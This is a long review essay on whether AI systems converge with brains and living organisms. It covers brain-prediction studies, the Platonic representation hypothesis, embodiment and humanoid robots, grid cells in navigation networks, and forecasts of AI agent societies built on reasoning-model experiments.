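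Oota and colleagues also compressed the models by storing their parameters less precisely or deleting some of them. Compression made the models worse at handling syntax, word forms and the links between sentences. Yet under most of the methods, how well the models predicted brain activity hardly changed unless the team deleted a large share of the parameters. A model can evidently lose some of the linguistic ability that every listener has and still predict listeners' brain activity just as well.

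A more basic problem is that larger models usually have wider layers, so the weighted sum has more numbers to draw on. Even a network with random parameters mixes recent words together in many different ways, and the more units it has, the more likely some of these mixtures are to track brain activity by chance. To test how much this matters, *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) compared each trained Pythia model, with layers ranging from 512 to 5,120 units across the models, with an untrained copy of the same size.

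The untrained models also predicted reading times and brain scans better as they got larger. The trained models' advantage shrank significantly with size in 14 of 20 tests, which covered five datasets and four network depths. On three of the datasets, it fell to zero at a few billion parameters. Much of what untrained models predict may have little to do with language. Earlier work that Lin and colleagues cite found that sentence length and position accounted for most of one untrained model's success on one of these datasets.

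Raugel and colleagues found that untrained models matched the brain very poorly, which seems to conflict with this. But they ran the prediction in the opposite direction, from brain activity to the model, and reduced every layer to 50 numbers, so a wider model had no extra numbers to predict with. Their result suggests that training makes models more like brains in some respects. The result from Lin and colleagues suggests that a rise in ordinary predictivity with size is weak evidence that models have become more like brains.

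*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies and concludes that larger and more capable models tend to match brains better. That conclusion seems too strong. Several of the studies support it, but Lin and colleagues found the reverse after controlling for width. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already came close to the best scores. Further training made those models better at predicting words but no better at predicting brains.

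### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A broader theory holds that capable systems come to represent the world in the same way because they all learn about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) named the theory after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same events. They argue that a network that learns enough from either will arrive at the same statistical model of those events.

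"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared 78 vision models and found that the more competent ones represented images more alike. It then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it listed the ten other pictures that a vision model represented as most similar, and for the picture's caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar. If two of those ten captions belong to pictures on the first list, the pair scores 0.2. The overall score is the average across all pairs. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models.

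Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence. More tasks leave fewer representations that serve them all, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also work out an idealised case. Some networks learn to tell things that occur together from things paired at random. Under certain assumptions, the similarity such a network assigns to two things *a* and *b* is

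log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + a constant

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose 10 per cent of scenes contain grass, 1 per cent contain a cow and 0.8 per cent contain both. The two then occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, so apart from the constant their similarity is log 8, or about 2.1. If each photograph corresponded to exactly one sentence and each sentence to one photograph, these frequencies would be the same in both. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities.

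Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their highest score for agreement between vision and language was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which they also acknowledge. They note that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and choose designs that suit the available chips, so some of the convergence may result from researchers' choices.

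The theory would extend to brains if they too learn an accurate model of the world. Huh and colleagues cite Yamins and colleagues as support, since brains and networks both have to extract structure from images and sounds. If the theory does extend to brains, the most accurate networks should predict the visual cortex best, but the later results on vision fit this prediction poorly.

### How much do the models agree?

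In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the size of the models inflates common measures of similarity between them. When two unrelated networks have 4,000 units each and are compared on only 1,000 images, some patterns will match by chance. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting the highest score makes this worse, since two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers. They estimated the effect by shuffling which image went with which caption and measuring the similarity that remained. After they corrected for it, most of the evidence that models were growing more similar in their overall arrangement of the data disappeared, but similarity in which items were close neighbours remained.

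Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pictures, so the ten nearest neighbours of a car might be the only other vehicles in the set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same type still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. In the larger set, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, and a car of the same make in the language model.

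The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of pictures rather than the ten nearest. The models therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped at first but made little difference beyond 100 to 250 words, so missing information can't fully explain the differences. They compare the result to Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick responds to warmth and a bat to echoes, although both share the same physical world.

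They also found that the most recent language models no longer followed the trend towards greater agreement with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) recovered the trend by using clear, detailed captions in place of Wikipedia's. A language model's agreement with vision models then correlated at 0.66 with its score on a test of general knowledge. It did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics problems, which have less to do with what things look like. But the study compared ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, about 1 per cent, so its result also concerns coarse agreement. Even by this measure, vision and language models overlapped by just over 0.3, against about 0.5 for models of the same type.

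Two other tests are more favourable to the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that what vision and language models have in common reflects fine distinctions in human judgments. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also tests how representations affect a model's output. For each word, the researchers found the direction of internal activity that most increased a language model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation roughly matched these directions to those in vision models. They then took a model that handles both pictures and text and added a rotated direction to its internal activity for one region of an image. The model named a different object in that region. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the shared structure had a predictable effect in another model.

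But some of the agreement may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, against 0.612. Some of that high score may be the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe, but some probably comes from the shared architecture. The trained models agreed most in how they represented a problem before reaching a decision, and less in how they reasoned about it.

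*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not show that two models represent the same thing. Two networks might both group pictures of cows together because cows usually stand on grass. Their groupings would match, but both networks would fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

### Why a good match doesn't show shared organisation

Networks with quite different designs can predict brain activity about equally well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that every architecture tested did so for the human visual cortex after training and fitting. CORnet-S has loops like those in the visual system, whereas a vision transformer compares every part of an image with every other part. If both get similar scores, we can't use the score to tell which has the brain's organisation.

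The procedure also doesn't measure most of what "organisation" means in this debate. If we shuffle the units in a layer, so that neighbouring units end up far apart, every prediction stays the same, because the weighted sums can take the same numbers from their new positions. Rotating the layer's activity, so that each new unit is a mixture of all the old ones, wouldn't change the predictions either, because a rotation leaves the penalty on the weights unchanged.

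The score is therefore the same whether each unit represents one variable or a mixture of several, although the two arrangements can use very different amounts of energy. The length of the connections doesn't affect the score either. Comparisons of nearest neighbours have the same limitation, because shuffling or rotating the units doesn't change the distances between images. A network could match every recording from the visual cortex without having any of its efficiency of wiring or its ability to maintain itself.

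The match is also one-sided, because a good score requires the layer to contain the brain's signals but allows it to contain much else. If half of the layer's units responded to watermarks, the fitted weights on those units could be close to zero and the score would barely drop. This may be why networks that rely on features very unlike those humans use can still predict brain activity moderately well.

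Even where networks do resemble brains, much of the resemblance could come from their training data. Language models learn from sentences that human brains produced, so we should expect their activity to have something in common with that of a person listening to a story. Vision models learn from photographs people chose to take, often with labels people wrote. Networks that learn from their own movements instead of human records would provide better evidence for convergence. In navigation networks of this kind, some researchers have found units like the brain's grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around.

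## Embodiment

Grid cells help an animal keep track of where its own movements have taken it, so they are useful only to something that moves. Many writers think general intelligence as a whole depends on having a body. They mean at least three different things by this, and the simplest offers little support for convergence.

### What counts as a body

In the simplest sense, a system is embodied if it has sensors and motors, as a self-driving car or a factory arm with a camera does.

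A body can also do work that a computer would otherwise have to. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that walked down a gentle slope without a motor or a controller, because its legs swung like pendulums. Engineers at Cornell University later added small motors so that a similar machine could cross level ground. In 2005 they reported that it used about 0.2 joules to carry each newton of its weight one metre, roughly what a person uses. They estimated 3.2 joules for Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot that kept tight control of every joint. Soft grippers use the same idea. One is a rubber bag of ground coffee that moulds itself around an object and stiffens when a pump removes the air, so no program has to work out the object's shape.

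In the third sense, an embodied system has a body it could lose. An animal dies if it doesn't eat, whereas a robot with a flat battery can be recharged.

The middle claim, that each demand pushes separate designs toward the features of living things, needs only the first two senses. Researchers can test it by optimising bodies and their controllers and checking whether the results resemble animals. The strong claim needs the third sense because it includes self-maintenance. Proving that an AGI must have cameras and arms would not establish the strong claim, because mechanics could maintain them.

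### The case for a body

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from the timing of evolution that the hard part of intelligence is sensing and moving well enough to survive, and that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can do that. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, while humans appeared only in the last few million years and writing in the last few thousand. Brooks built walking robots from layers of simple reflexes, with no central model of their surroundings, because a robot can sense its surroundings whenever it needs information.

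The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because well over a billion of those years passed before complex cells evolved. Their evolution was a problem of chemistry and had little to do with sensing or walking.

*How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard, 2006) argues that a body helps with learning because it produces well-organised data about cause and effect. A child who picks up a toy and turns it over gets matching signals from eyes and fingers, and learns how each movement changes those signals, while a passive observer only gets whatever data happens to be available. This is a good reason to expect a body to help with learning, although it doesn't show that nothing else could provide such data.

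More recent defenders of embodiment go further. Bennett calls the idea of AI as a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. He argues that a body limits what a system can do and implies some of its goals. Pezzulo and Levin describe tadpoles whose eyes researchers had transplanted to the tail. The eyes connected to the spinal cord rather than the brain, but the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw, without further evolution. Few robots would cope if an engineer moved their cameras like this. The example shows how adaptable living bodies are, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system needs a body.

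Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) rely on the third sense of embodiment in *Narrow and general intelligence*, an editorial that introduces a dozen papers on AGI and robots. Many of the editors believe that human intelligence is general because people have to keep themselves alive in changing and often hostile conditions. If an AGI needed the same motive, the strong claim would become much more plausible. However, an account of how humans became intelligent doesn't rule out other ways of developing general intelligence.

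### Learning from other people's bodies

The usual reply is that people have already written down or filmed much of what they learned through their bodies. A person can learn that hot pans burn from someone who has touched one. A model trained on enough text and video could likewise learn the results of embodied experience without having any.

*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) tested this reply in practice. It connected GPT Astra, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, to a humanoid robot called the Unitree G1. Robot designers often put a second trained network between the model that plans and the controller that moves the limbs. HomeBody leaves out this network, so Astra chooses directly from ready-made skills, such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer. Astra also keeps a record of where it has seen things. In a new kitchen that the system had not been trained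 on, the robot cleared up coffee bags and old cartons. When a user asked for medicine that was out of sight, the robot fetched it.

Astra evidently had a lot of knowledge about kitchens without having lived in one. But other software handled the walking and grasping, so the test supports the reply much more strongly for deciding what to do than for physical skill.

### A proof without a body

In November 2026, an AI without a body helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann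 Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check, in which a separately written program went through all 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on and found no errors.

Alpöge chose the approach. He had found two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a situation in the full problem where they might work together again. Claude then took over more and more of the work. The proof repeats one construction in a long chain, and Claude suggested a length for the chain that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, so Claude was clearly doing more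 than filling in the details of his argument.

The proof refutes the claim that a system needs its own body to do intellectual work at the top of a field. Claude has no limbs, and its survival did not depend on the result. The proof also counts against Brooks's expectation that machines would first learn to get around in the world and that reasoning would then be fairly easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec was closer to the truth in 1988, when he observed that computers can match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Brooks was probably right that bodily skill is harder than reasoning, but wrong that it has to come first.

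Intelligence might still have to come from embodied experience at some point, even if each new system doesn't need its own. Claude learned from the writing of people who had bodies, and mathematics began with people counting and measuring things. An AI that reached a similar level without any human records would settle the question, but Claude was trained on them.

Mathematics also suits a system without a body unusually well, because everything relevant can be written down and a program such as Lean can reject a faulty step. A defender of embodiment might say that Claude found out its mistakes from Lean as a child does from the physical world. That seems fair, but it suggests that a learner needs reliable feedback, which it can get with or without a body.

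### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Physical work in unfamiliar places is still much less reliable. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test in which humanoid robots from Figure, a Californian company, had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots finished the whole task in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese account of the test. If every task had this success rate and failures were unrelated, a robot given three tasks would finish all of them in fewer than one home in five.

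Figure also tested a version of the model with the same hardware and task data that had not first learned from Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour, and it succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. No single task in the test made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, so the robots weren't just repeating what they had seen most often. The low success rate without Index strengthens the reply that records can carry what bodies have learned, and extends it to physical skills. It also means that much of the robots' likeness to people in how they fold a towel is inherited rather than convergent.

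Robots do better where the work is repetitive and the surroundings stay the same. Figure said in 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. A household robot has to deal with a different bed in each home and whatever someone has left on the floor.

After the Riemann proof, a body looks unnecessary for an AGI that only has to do intellectual tasks. One that also had to do housework would need sensors and motors, but we can infer little from that about how it must work inside.

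### Bodies that evolve and learn

Engineers designed the bodies of these robots, but in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) let bodies evolve in a simulation. Each creature had a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs with motorised joints, which allowed about 10¹⁸ bodies. A run started with 576 random bodies. Each creature learned to control its body by trial and error over 5 million steps, and its final score was its fitness.

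The program then repeatedly picked four creatures at random and copied the best one with a mutation, such as an extra pair of limbs. Each time, it also removed the oldest creature in the population. The copy inherited its parent's body but had to learn to move from scratch. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations. Some populations evolved on flat ground and others among hills, steps and rubble. A third set had to push a box across the rough ground.

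The team took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. The bodies that had evolved to push boxes did better on seven of the eight tasks than those that had evolved on flat ground. The difference was larger when the creatures had only a fifth of the usual training. The harder environment had produced bodies that made learning easier in general.

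The creatures also evolved to use less energy for their mass, and more of them became stable without active control, though nobody had selected for either property. Within ten generations, they needed half as long to reach a given level of skill. At any one stage of evolution, the more efficient bodies tended to perform better and learn faster, probably because a body that makes good use of its own weight and swing is easier to control. This is some of the best evidence for the middle claim, because a demand for skilled movement produced energy efficiency as a by-product.

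The bodies did not converge on one plan. The successful ones included creatures with two, three and four legs, with and without arms, and no known animal species has three legs. Some of this variety came from the method, because creatures competed in groups of only four, which let different lineages survive side by side. Some of the likeness to animals also came from the method. Gupta and colleagues allowed only bodies with matching left and right sides, so the experiment can't show that evolution favours symmetry.

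Two other studies provide a little evidence on symmetry. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), robots that could learn during their lives tended to become more symmetric than robots that only evolved. They also took 8 generations to reach a speed that the others reached in 21. But in *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021), which used different rules for building bodies, learning led to big, disproportionate robots with a few long limbs. Physics seems to favour bodies that are easy to control, but what those bodies look like depends heavily on the available parts.

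### Grid cells in artificial navigators

Grid cells offer a more detailed comparison because they involve a network's inner workings. Each cell fires at places that form a hexagonal lattice. The cells are grouped into modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position.

This arrangement helps with path integration, which is tracking position by adding up one's own movements. A step north always passes activity from a given cell in a module to the same other cell, so one rule works everywhere. A single module can't tell apart places that are one lattice spacing apart, but several modules with different spacings can, much as the two hands of a clock together give the time.

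Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network to do path integration in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. It received the speed and turning of a simulated rat and had to output the activity that the rat's place cells and head direction cells would have. Place cells are neurons that fire in particular places, and head direction cells are neurons that fire when the animal faces a particular way. After 15 seconds the network's error averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network. Of the 512 units in one layer, 129 had grid-like activity. The team retrained the network 100 times, and on average 23 per cent of the units were grid-like.

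Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that had to find goals in mazes. The agent reached them more often than a human expert did, and took shortcuts as soon as they opened. In the simple arena, silencing the most grid-like units in its memory of the goal hurt its performance more than silencing other units did. Training a network to navigate had apparently produced the brain's solution, but grid-like units appeared only when training included something like dropout, which silences a random half of the layer's units at each step. That requirement weakens what otherwise seems like excellent evidence for convergence.

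Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, varied many more of the researchers' choices. They trained over 11,000 networks on path integration, mostly with settings close to those that had produced grids before. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit passed the test. Most networks learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres, but few had any grid-like units.

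The result depended mainly on the form of the answer the network had to give. Grids did not appear when it had to give coordinates, or the activity of place cells that simply respond less with distance from a favourite spot. They appeared when each simulated place cell also had a ring of suppression around that spot, which real place cells lack. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why with a simplified formula for how strongly a repeating pattern grows in the network:

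*F*(*k*) = *α*ₑ*σ*ₑ e^(−*σ*ₑ²*k*²/2) − *α*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ e^(−*σ*ᵢ²*k*²/2)

Here *k* is higher for patterns that repeat at shorter distances, *α*ₑ and *σ*ₑ are the strength and width of the excitation, and *α*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are those of the suppression. Without suppression, *F* is largest at *k* = 0, which means no repetition. With the right amount of suppression, the peak moves to a higher *k*, and the network can develop a lattice with the corresponding spacing. The researchers' choice of target therefore largely determined the grid.

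When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells the varied sizes and multiple firing locations of real ones, the networks tracked their position just as well but developed no grid cells. Banino's 100 retrainings had changed only the random starting point, so they could show that the result didn't depend on luck, but not whether it depended on the researchers' design choices.

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like units in networks trained on non-spatial tasks too, and concluded that grids are an effective code in general. But the units appeared only with suitable training settings, so the finding could equally mean that grid-like patterns are easy to produce if one looks for the right settings.

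Dorrell and Whittington (2026) argue in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that researchers now largely agree on when grid cells are the best solution. They compared codes for position, assuming that the cells' activity can't be negative and has a fixed overall size. In the table, "simple readout" means roughly that the position has to be recoverable from a weighted sum of the cells' activity, while a flexible readout can respond to combinations of cells.

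| Number of neurons | Path integration required? | Readout | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Either | Either | Place cells |
| Scarce | No | Simple | Place cells |
| Scarce | No | Flexible | Cells that each fire in several scattered places |
| Scarce | Yes | Simple | One module of grid cells |
| Scarce | Yes | Flexible | Several modules of grid cells, as in the brain |

This partly restores the case for convergence, because the right combination of demands favours the brain's code without anyone specifying a lattice. But only one of these combinations produces that code. Even networks that develop grids may not use them as the brain does. Dorrell and Whittington report that in standard trained networks, units that respond in stripes seem to do the path integration, and the networks can do it without their grid units. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin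 of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) likewise concludes that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

An engineer can also take a simpler approach and store a robot's position as two precise numbers, updating them with a couple of additions each time it moves. Brains have no such numbers and must represent position with noisy neurons that can't fire at a negative rate. Grid cells may well be an excellent way to work within those limits, but a robot with an ordinary processor doesn't have them.

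### Why robots look like people

Many commercial robots now have two arms and two legs. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports an estimate by Counterpoint Research that companies shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total above 38,000. There are good reasons to think that their resemblance to the human body is mostly not convergence.

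Homes have stairs, door handles and high shelves because people have legs, hands and a certain height. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids to clean cluttered homes, where earlier automation struggled. A robot with roughly human proportions can use the same stairs and tools as its owner. It can also learn more directly from recordings of people, because its arms and hands can make similar movements. Appearance may also matter, since most of the growth Counterpoint found came from theme parks, shops and other public places.

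Robots designed for places that weren't built for people mostly don't take the human form, which suggests that physics doesn't favour it. NASA's Mars rovers have six wheels. In factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, they mostly use single arms bolted to the floor. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, many times the number of humanoids shipped in 2026. Even in homes, which are built for people, the most successful robot is still a wheeled disc that vacuums the floor.

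Legs seem to have a physical advantage on steep or broken ground, where four-legged robots can go and ordinary wheels can't. But some engineers have put powered wheels on the ends of the legs, so the robot can roll along a pavement and step up a kerb. No animal could grow such a limb, and it may suit a city better than a foot does.

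## Social ability

Social ability can mean an individual animal's or machine's skill at anticipating what others will do, which depends on what those others know and want. A robot that shares a kitchen with people needs this skill. The term can also mean a group's ability to work together so closely that it becomes one larger unit. Biologists have a theory about each ability, and several researchers with positions at Google have combined the two theories into a forecast about AI.

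### Brains and group size

The social brain hypothesis holds that primates evolved large brains mainly to handle life in groups. A monkey has to keep track of its own rank and allies, and of how the others get on with one another. A troop of 10 contains 45 pairs of animals, and a troop of 50 contains 1,225. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, tended to live in larger groups. Extending the trend to the human neocortex gave a predicted group size of about 150.

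Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, add that people with more friends tend to have larger brain areas for theory of mind. They take these correlations as evidence that selection still favours a social brain. But we can't tell from a correlation which came first. Large brains might have evolved for another reason and then made large groups possible. Having many friends might also enlarge the areas a person uses to understand them.

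In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because they have to remember where and when fruit ripens, or because fruit supplies the energy a large brain needs. Orangutans have large brains but spend much of their time alone. Evans and colleagues write that primate intelligence grew with group size and "not habitat difficulty", but that question is still open.

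Competition between learners can drive machines to develop new skills. In 2019 OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. The agents had no human examples to copy, so this is fair evidence that social competition can produce cleverness in machines as well as animals, but it doesn't show that the agents' networks were organised like brains.

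Language models acquired their social skills from text, without having to live among people. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika report that these models do about as well as people on tests of theory of mind, and find this unsurprising because the stories and comment threads the models learn from are full of people guessing at one another's thoughts.

### When separate units become one

In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed what they called the major transitions in evolution. In most of them, things that could once reproduce by themselves came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. A bacterium that settled inside another cell became the mitochondrion, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in which most workers never breed.

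Agüera y Arcas and Manyika think that people in modern cities have gone through something similar, since few could survive alone in the woods. The comparison seems too loose, because city dwellers depend on one another for food but still have their own children, whereas a liver cell leaves no descendants outside the body except in rare cases such as transmissible cancers.

A group of this kind is hard to hold together, because any member that breeds at the others' expense will leave more offspring. The biologist William Hamilton worked out when helping can evolve anyway. A gene for helping spreads if

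*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the sibling has to gain more than two offspring for each one the helper loses. The cells of an animal all descend from one fertilised egg, which makes *r* almost 1. A skin cell that dies for the body loses nothing genetically, because the same genes pass on through the egg or sperm.

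### The forecast of agent societies

Evans and colleagues argue that AI will follow the path of these transitions. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all, and writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of this social intelligence into institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

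They expect AI agents to continue the sequence. An agent that faces a hard problem can already start copies of itself, give each a subtask and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could form its own group and dissolve it afterwards. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, develops the idea and suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. According to Neely's summary of the essay in *Agent networks* (2026), much of the intelligence would lie in the rules and procedures that connect the agents, and a well-organised group of models could often beat a single, nominally smarter model.

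If the forecast is right, AI will share two of life's organisational principles: cooperation that forms larger units and control spread over many scales. Some of the same researchers think people and AI might merge into joint units. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026) describes a working group on this idea. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and Bratton organised the group with Alice Guan of Google, and Google paid for part of the meeting.

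The history only partly supports the forecast. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so individual brains improved a great deal on the way to language and law. Brains then stopped growing, so later gains had to come mostly from groups, but engineers can keep making a single model larger.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists large groups of agents as only one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are larger models, new kinds of AI and AI that improves itself, and all four could happen at once. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), which the DeepMind Institute published two months after the essay on agent societies, lists the same four routes.

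Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down). Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. For every copy of an AI that runs today, developers could then run more copies than there are people. They could also use the same computation for fewer, larger models, so more computation doesn't by itself favour societies of AIs.

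### A conversation inside one model

The forecast's main experimental support comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. The paper studies reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely.

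Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They also tested DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on the same problems. These are closely related models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted conversational behaviours in each answer, such as asking and answering a question or switching approaches. It also counted instances of twelve roles that psychologists use to describe group discussions, including asking for opinions and showing tension.

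A second AI model, GPT-5.2, counted the four main conversational behaviours similarly, with an average agreement of 0.855, where 1 is perfect. Agreement with a human rater ranged from 0.63 for questions and answers to 0.86 for conflicts between perspectives. Reasoning models write more, so they have more chances to show any behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the models on the same problems and adjusted for length. The table gives the remaining differences in percentage points.

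| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | 19.1 | 34.4 |
| Asking for information, opinions or suggestions | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Showing disagreement, tension or antagonism | 16.2 | 45.0 |
| Showing agreement, solidarity or relief | 27.8 | 31.2 |

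QwQ-32B also showed conflicts between perspectives more often, by 29.3 points. Instruction-tuned models of every size, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, rarely behaved in these ways. DeepSeek-R1 did so more on hard problems, such as graduate-level science, than on simple logic.

These differences are large, but they depend on what counts as conversation. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, though someone checking a sum alone might say it. Gemini also sorted each answer into separate voices with their own personalities, and found five in one chemistry solution. Kim and colleagues tested this method on 1,196 human debates, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test couldn't show whether Gemini would find several voices in one person thinking aloud. Kim and colleagues deliberately leave open whether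 the model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one.

They next tried to cause the behaviour directly. In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, they found a pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and about two-thirds of its occurrences are in conversation. They strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening it raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and increased all four conversational behaviours. The model also checked its results against the target almost six more times per puzzle.

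Other results from the same experiment make a social explanation for the doubled accuracy less convincing. Weakening the pattern reduced all four conversational behaviours, but accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns raised accuracy by only 4.2 points more than strengthening random patterns of other kinds. Perhaps "Oh!" helps mainly because it prompts the model to look again.

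The last experiment bears most directly on convergence. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model without instruction tuning, on the same kind of puzzle. The reward was 90 per cent for correct answers and 10 per cent for correct formatting, with none for dialogue. Over 250 rounds of training, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent. The model's output also began to include questions to itself and objections to its own suggestions. By round 120 the output used "we" and contained what Gemini classified as two distinct voices. Shifts of perspective increased until about round 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased, and the voices competed more than they cooperated.

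Some models were first trained on either worked examples written as dialogues or correct solutions written in a single voice. After 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, the Qwen models trained on dialogues reached about 38 per cent accuracy, and those trained on single-voice solutions reached 28 per cent. For Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the figures after 150 rounds were 40 and 18 per cent. Models trained on puzzle dialogues also learned faster on a different task, telling true political headlines from false ones. However, the Qwen model trained without dialogues eventually caught up with the one trained on them.

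### Discovered or inherited?

Evans and colleagues conclude that optimisation alone led these models to rediscover that good reasoning is a social process. Their claim that nobody trained the models to do this is doubtful for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in a 2025 *Nature* article that they had started its training with thousands of examples of "a conversational, human-aligned thinking process".

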